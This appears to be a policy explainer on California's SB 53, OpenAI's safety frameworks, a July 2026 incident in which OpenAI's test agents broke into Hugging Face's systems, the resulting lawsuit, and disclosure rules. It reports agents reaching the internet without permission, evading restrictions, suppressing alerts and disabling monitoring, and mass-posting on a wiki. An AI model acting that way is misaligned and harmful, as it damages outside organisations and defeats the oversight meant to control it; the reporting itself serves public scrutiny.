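For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI mainly left out a label. The complaint about manipulation has little basis, because the framework describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory" and defines no tiers. The serious gap is in loss of control, where the second tier includes models that can reliably avoid detection even when the developer monitors their reasoning. The public cannot tell from a rating for hacking or biology whether Astra had reached that tier.

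It is less clear that OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers. Forlini describes a commitment to assign each new model a tier in every category, but the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is weaker. Under the framework, the company uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews them when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The document contains no express promise to publish a model's tier.

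The Midas Project has a stronger argument if the framework and the law are read together. OpenAI states in the framework that it documents the results of its risk assessments in the transparency report required by SB 53. That report must be public and must summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. If OpenAI had placed Astra in a tier for loss of control, it would be hard to argue that the tier was not a result. If it had not, it would have to explain why placing Astra in a tier was not appropriate or practicable.

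OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That is a reasonable answer for hacking, where the two sets of definitions are nearly the same, but it does not explain what happened to the assessment of loss of control, which according to the Midas Project has no counterpart in the Preparedness Framework.

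OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, or given them only to the EU's AI Office. If a court found a violation and counted each incomplete release report as one, the three reports could bring fines of up to $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, three tiers for each of three releases would make nine violations, with fines of up to $9 million. The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, after the July escape.

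### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, because a company may adopt any safety plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Careful companies therefore have a reason to promise less.

Suppose two developers each give outside evaluators ten days with a new model. One had promised two weeks, and the other had promised to "consult external experts as appropriate". Only the first has broken the law, although they did the same amount of testing. Its lawyers will probably suggest similarly vague wording for next year.

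The risk also grows with the number of commitments. If a company has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally breaking any one commitment in a year, and the chances are independent, it has a 19 per cent chance of breaking at least one if its framework contains four specific commitments, and an 87 per cent chance if it contains 40.

OpenAI's two documents fit this pattern. In the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set specific safeguards for each level of capability and promised to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which it chose as its legal framework, it promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is where it sets out practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

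The difference has other possible explanations. OpenAI had to write one document for two legal systems, and it may have wanted room to change its tests as models improved. It still publishes the more detailed framework, and a materially misleading claim about that framework could still break the law. The comparison shows that a company can keep its most specific promises outside its legal framework, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so to avoid liability.

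The low fines give developers less reason to write vague commitments, but they are also too small to enforce specific ones well. In the example with 40 commitments, the company would expect two breaches a year and fines of at most $2 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably matter more.

A developer can also weaken a promise after making it. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but doesn't clearly require it to do so before relying on the change. A company might drop its two-week testing period on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. Until then, customers would be reading a promise that no longer applied, although the company would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements if it repeated the promise.

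### Minimum standards, auditors and public comparison

The most direct remedy is a law requiring every framework to give a test, a threshold and a matching safeguard for each kind of risk, and requiring the developer to publish where each new model falls against those thresholds. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, goes further and argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. A company with a poor plan could then be breaking the law even if it followed that plan.

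A legislature may choose the wrong minimum requirements. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and makes them disclose evidence, which governments can check and use to write better rules later.

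Singer and colleagues consider the level of detail in the frameworks one of the decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that several people who worked on it have since joined organisations with an interest in these decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

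Checking is currently the weaker half of the arrangement. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to another California Assembly analysis. These would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far they were involved, but it could report no involvement.

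An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found out whether it had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. But auditors who only compare a company's conduct with its promises can check little against a promise to act "as appropriate", so audits would work best alongside minimum requirements for what companies' statements contain. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that support for compulsory audits is growing in California and dozens of countries, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

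Public comparison costs much less and is already happening. The Midas Project made both complaints by comparing OpenAI's frameworks with what the company had published about its models, and it needed no access to the models. Rivals' frameworks are public too, so a customer or journalist can see when one company promises less than the others. SB 53 adds some pressure by requiring each large developer to describe its approach to adopting the industry's consensus best practices. But public comparison rewards good wording. A company with an impressive framework and careless staff could look better than a careful company with a modest framework, until an auditor or whistleblower revealed the difference.

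### New York, Illinois and the next California bills

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The bill New York's legislature first passed would have dealt more directly with weak promises. According to ARI, it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Lawmakers still disagree about definitions and which companies to cover, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills in several states with rules abroad.

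California may soon require much more. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, co-sponsored by Encode AI and the Secure AI Project (*ASSURE Act*, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the bill as SB 53 with stronger enforcement and "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work within the companies. The bill would lower the computing threshold to the EU's level of 10²⁵ calculations and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Evaluators inside OpenAI could have seen whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the required safeguards without waiting for a watchdog to compare documents.

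Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would also regulate how fast companies develop AI. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, it combines transparency requirements with limits on computing resources. Mowshowitz adds that it would cap the share of computing power that developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. He endorses both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring both.

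Congress could override these laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft not yet formally introduced, which would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress passed such a ban without imposing an equivalent federal duty, developers' frameworks could become voluntary again.

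## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally compromised systems outside the company, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no system card and no customers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November.

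### Who noticed, and when the public found out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | Opened an incident after agents had caused an outage, then repaired the service and let tests resume |
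| 11 July | OpenAI's agents | Broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received an alert from its own security monitoring |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Connected the activity behind the alert with the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Published a full technical report |

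Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, having disclosed it three days before OpenAI's alert. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in its August account, OpenAI says it found the connection itself and then informed Hugging Face. The two versions may partly agree, because OpenAI could have recognised its own agents from Hugging Face's public notice.

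OpenAI's first statement left many questions unanswered. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes similar pressure from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Hugging Face had published its own technical account by 29 July, as Fortune reported, four weeks before OpenAI did. OpenAI therefore wrote its report knowing that readers could compare it with Hugging Face's.

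OpenAI also revised its July statement as it learned more. It added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. It later said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate, and that its forthcoming Astra model had not taken part. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes do not show that reporting failed as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at the time.

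The August report contained the most damaging information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says it describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The leaders who handled the outage in early July had not understood the importance of what their colleagues saw in May, so they treated it as a security fault to repair and did not ask why agents were getting round their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. OpenAI made its first public statement eight weeks after the late-May observations, and the public learned of those observations five weeks later.

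The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the technical findings of its investigation. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a separate report on the models' behaviour the same day.

Even then the public record was incomplete. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, as anyone could have done. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for future disclosures.

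On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. The framework sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which OpenAI's models behave in unintended ways. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) add that the company was introducing a new way for staff to report safety problems internally, which might have helped in May.

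### What OpenAI told the authorities

It is harder to establish what OpenAI told public authorities, and when. Its August summary gives the date it informed Hugging Face but does not mention informing any authority. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. In California, Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", a remark that Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) takes from Politico. His remark does not show whether OpenAI or his office made the first approach.

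In 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee later oversaw the company's review of the July incident.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the investigation covered other incidents besides the one at Hugging Face.

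### What the attorney general alleges

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm. No court has ruled on his allegations.

The complaint focuses on two assurances that Bonta calls misleading. He says OpenAI repeatedly told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly, and that it tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed safeguards while testing them, broke its own internal policies and continued even when it had evidence that its security could not contain the models.

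OpenAI has conceded some of the underlying facts, though not that it misled anyone.

| Allegation | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without the safeguards it applies to its products | It acknowledges that these tests ran with reduced safeguards, and explains that the aim was to find out what the models could do |
| It did not monitor the tests properly | It acknowledges that its monitors of the models' reasoning did not run on them |
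| It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | It acknowledges that some signals should have prompted an earlier response |
| It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The complaint attributes this figure to OpenAI itself, and the company's published reply to the suit does not discuss it |
| It refused to give investigators detailed information | It says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so |

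The figure of more than 80 is hard to interpret without a definition. It could include agents that briefly opened a forbidden web page as well as agents that attacked another organisation. The complaint's introduction also does not state how many tests OpenAI ran or over what period. Still, six reports in September cover only a small part of 80 incidents, and the public cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the six most serious.

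Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If that is accurate, OpenAI was promising openness in public while withholding details from an official with the power to demand them. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a reader's breakdown of the complaint, Vinyas (2026) calls such stonewalling "pretty damning" if it happened, because it would be hard to believe that OpenAI made its public statements about transparency in good faith. OpenAI may have had legitimate grounds for some redactions, such as to avoid exposing other organisations' unrepaired security flaws, and so far the public has only Bonta's description of what the company handed over.

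Cruise paid penalties because a crash report required by a federal order was incomplete. Bonta's suit does not depend on any comparable report from OpenAI.

### The legal grounds and the remedies

The suit rests on two general laws, both much older than modern AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Vinyas, Bonta argues under this law that OpenAI made false or misleading statements about safety, that its agents used deception to get into other people's systems, and that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair.

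His second ground is public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights or property of a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's air or a person blocking a public road. Bonta argues in the complaint that the intrusions obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected device at risk. This ground does not require him to prove that a statement was false. It also suits victims such as Hugging Face, whose injury did not come from relying on OpenAI's promises about its products. But a court would have to accept that a company's internal experiments can be a public nuisance in the same way as a factory's pollution.

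SB 53 is not among the grounds Vinyas lists. The older laws have no thresholds like SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk. They also let Bonta challenge OpenAI's public statements without first establishing what its safety framework required.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted each of 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

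Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unfair practices, end the nuisance, return money it gained unfairly, surrender the resulting profits and pay the state's legal fees. The orders to change its practices, which Vinyas finds "somewhat underspecified", could matter more than the penalties. Other states suing OpenAI have made more specific demands, including that it be required to disclose incidents and to halt new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. Those suits mostly concern alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, while California's focuses on harm to the owners of the systems that the agents attacked and to the public.

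OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new disclosure rules, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not make OpenAI's assurances true. The reports are a better defence because few companies publish so much about a failure, although most of that information appeared after the damage and public pressure. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its October report that agents used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

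This could discourage other developers from publishing as much. A court could reduce that effect by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty and by basing liability on what a company promised and did before the incident.

The filing is the latest reported step in court. On 22 November Bonta defended it in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case could move fast enough to have any effect unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI while the case is pending.

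### Why release documents and product monitoring missed the danger

No system card was due for the research model behind most of the July activity, however dangerous it became, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part. But a card for a released model mainly has to describe the product customers will get, with its filters and system prompt in place.

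After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during this kind of hacking test. Running the model with ChatGPT's system prompt and supporting software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Suppose a model does this in 5 of every 100 internal tests, but in 5 of every 10,000 with those protections. A developer that ran 500 tests on the product would have only about a 22 per cent chance of seeing it even once. The developer could therefore honestly report no attempts in the card while the same model was regularly attacking the company's own systems.

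Monitoring of released products also failed to catch the problem, because it relies on customers' conversations, ratings and complaints, and an internal test produces none of these. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems, but product usage data would not have linked that intruder to an OpenAI experiment.

OpenAI's automated monitors read the models' written reasoning during many large training runs and during most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a model that behaves differently may be harder to detect.

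OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI made these costly decisions itself. The 30-minute rule is specific enough for an auditor to check against the company's records, but outsiders without access to them cannot tell whether staff follow it.

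### Whether to tie disclosure to releases

Most disclosure rules still take effect when a company releases a model, for good practical reasons. A release is a public event with a date, so anyone can notice a missing document, as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers already test models and write cards at that point, so the extra cost is low. A company that cannot sell a model until it publishes the test results has a strong reason to finish them. Customers also need the information when they decide whether to buy.

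But launches are hurried, and developers face pressure to cut anything that could delay one. A safety team with a week to finish a report before launch may copy last year's reasoning or skip a test that takes ten days. Adding requirements could make this worse by taking researchers away from studying the model when they are busiest.

The release date may also be too late. By the time customers get a model, staff may have used it for months, with fewer restrictions and more access to the company's systems. Someone could already have stolen its weights. If every safety check leads up to the launch, employees may start to treat internal use as safe, although the July incident happened during internal use. A developer could also avoid writing an embarrassing report about its best model by using the model only internally, which would leave the public knowing less about the most capable systems.

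Requiring a full report before internal use begins would cover this period. However, training produces many intermediate versions, and staff may try dozens of them, so it is unclear which one should trigger the report. The rush to finish the report would still happen, only earlier, and companies would resist describing products that competitors do not yet know about.

Reporting at fixed intervals avoids some of these difficulties. For example, a developer could report every three months on the risks from all the models it had used, released or not. The report could leave out small experiments and focus on models well ahead of anything on sale. A delay of a month or two would give staff time to write carefully and would protect launch plans. SB 53's summaries of internal risks already follow roughly this schedule, but the public cannot read them.

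A quarterly report would not by itself have prevented the July incident. If the report for April to June had been due at the end of July, it would have arrived almost three weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Preparing it might still have helped, because someone would have had to ask every team in early July what it had seen since April. The observations from late May could then have reached the people deciding whether to resume the tests.

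Periodic reports also depend on one quarter's models resembling the next quarter's. If a developer finds in March that its safeguards are adequate with a safety margin, readers can reasonably rely on that finding in May if the models have improved only a little. When progress is faster, the developer needs a wider margin or more frequent reports. In either case, an attack on another company requires a separate incident report within days.

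### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can understate a risk in a periodic report it writes itself as easily as in a system card. Anthropic publishes risk reports separately from its system cards. METR reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was accelerating.

When a developer's models speed up research on their successors, the developer may have less time to find and fix faults in each one. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At twice the pace, a three-month-old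 report is as outdated as a six-month-old report used to be.

Readers cannot check most of this themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible safety concern, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the same risk, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. The public does at least have the judgement of METR, which saw the evidence and was willing to contradict the company. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it again. A regulator with a right to the unredacted version could check both the estimate and the reasons for the redactions.

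Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of research, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

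Anthropic thus accepted that the threshold applied without conceding that its August report was wrong. METR's findings, the listing, or both may have prompted the statement, since a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. Whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in August depends partly on what its staff already expected then, and outsiders cannot establish that from the redacted documents.
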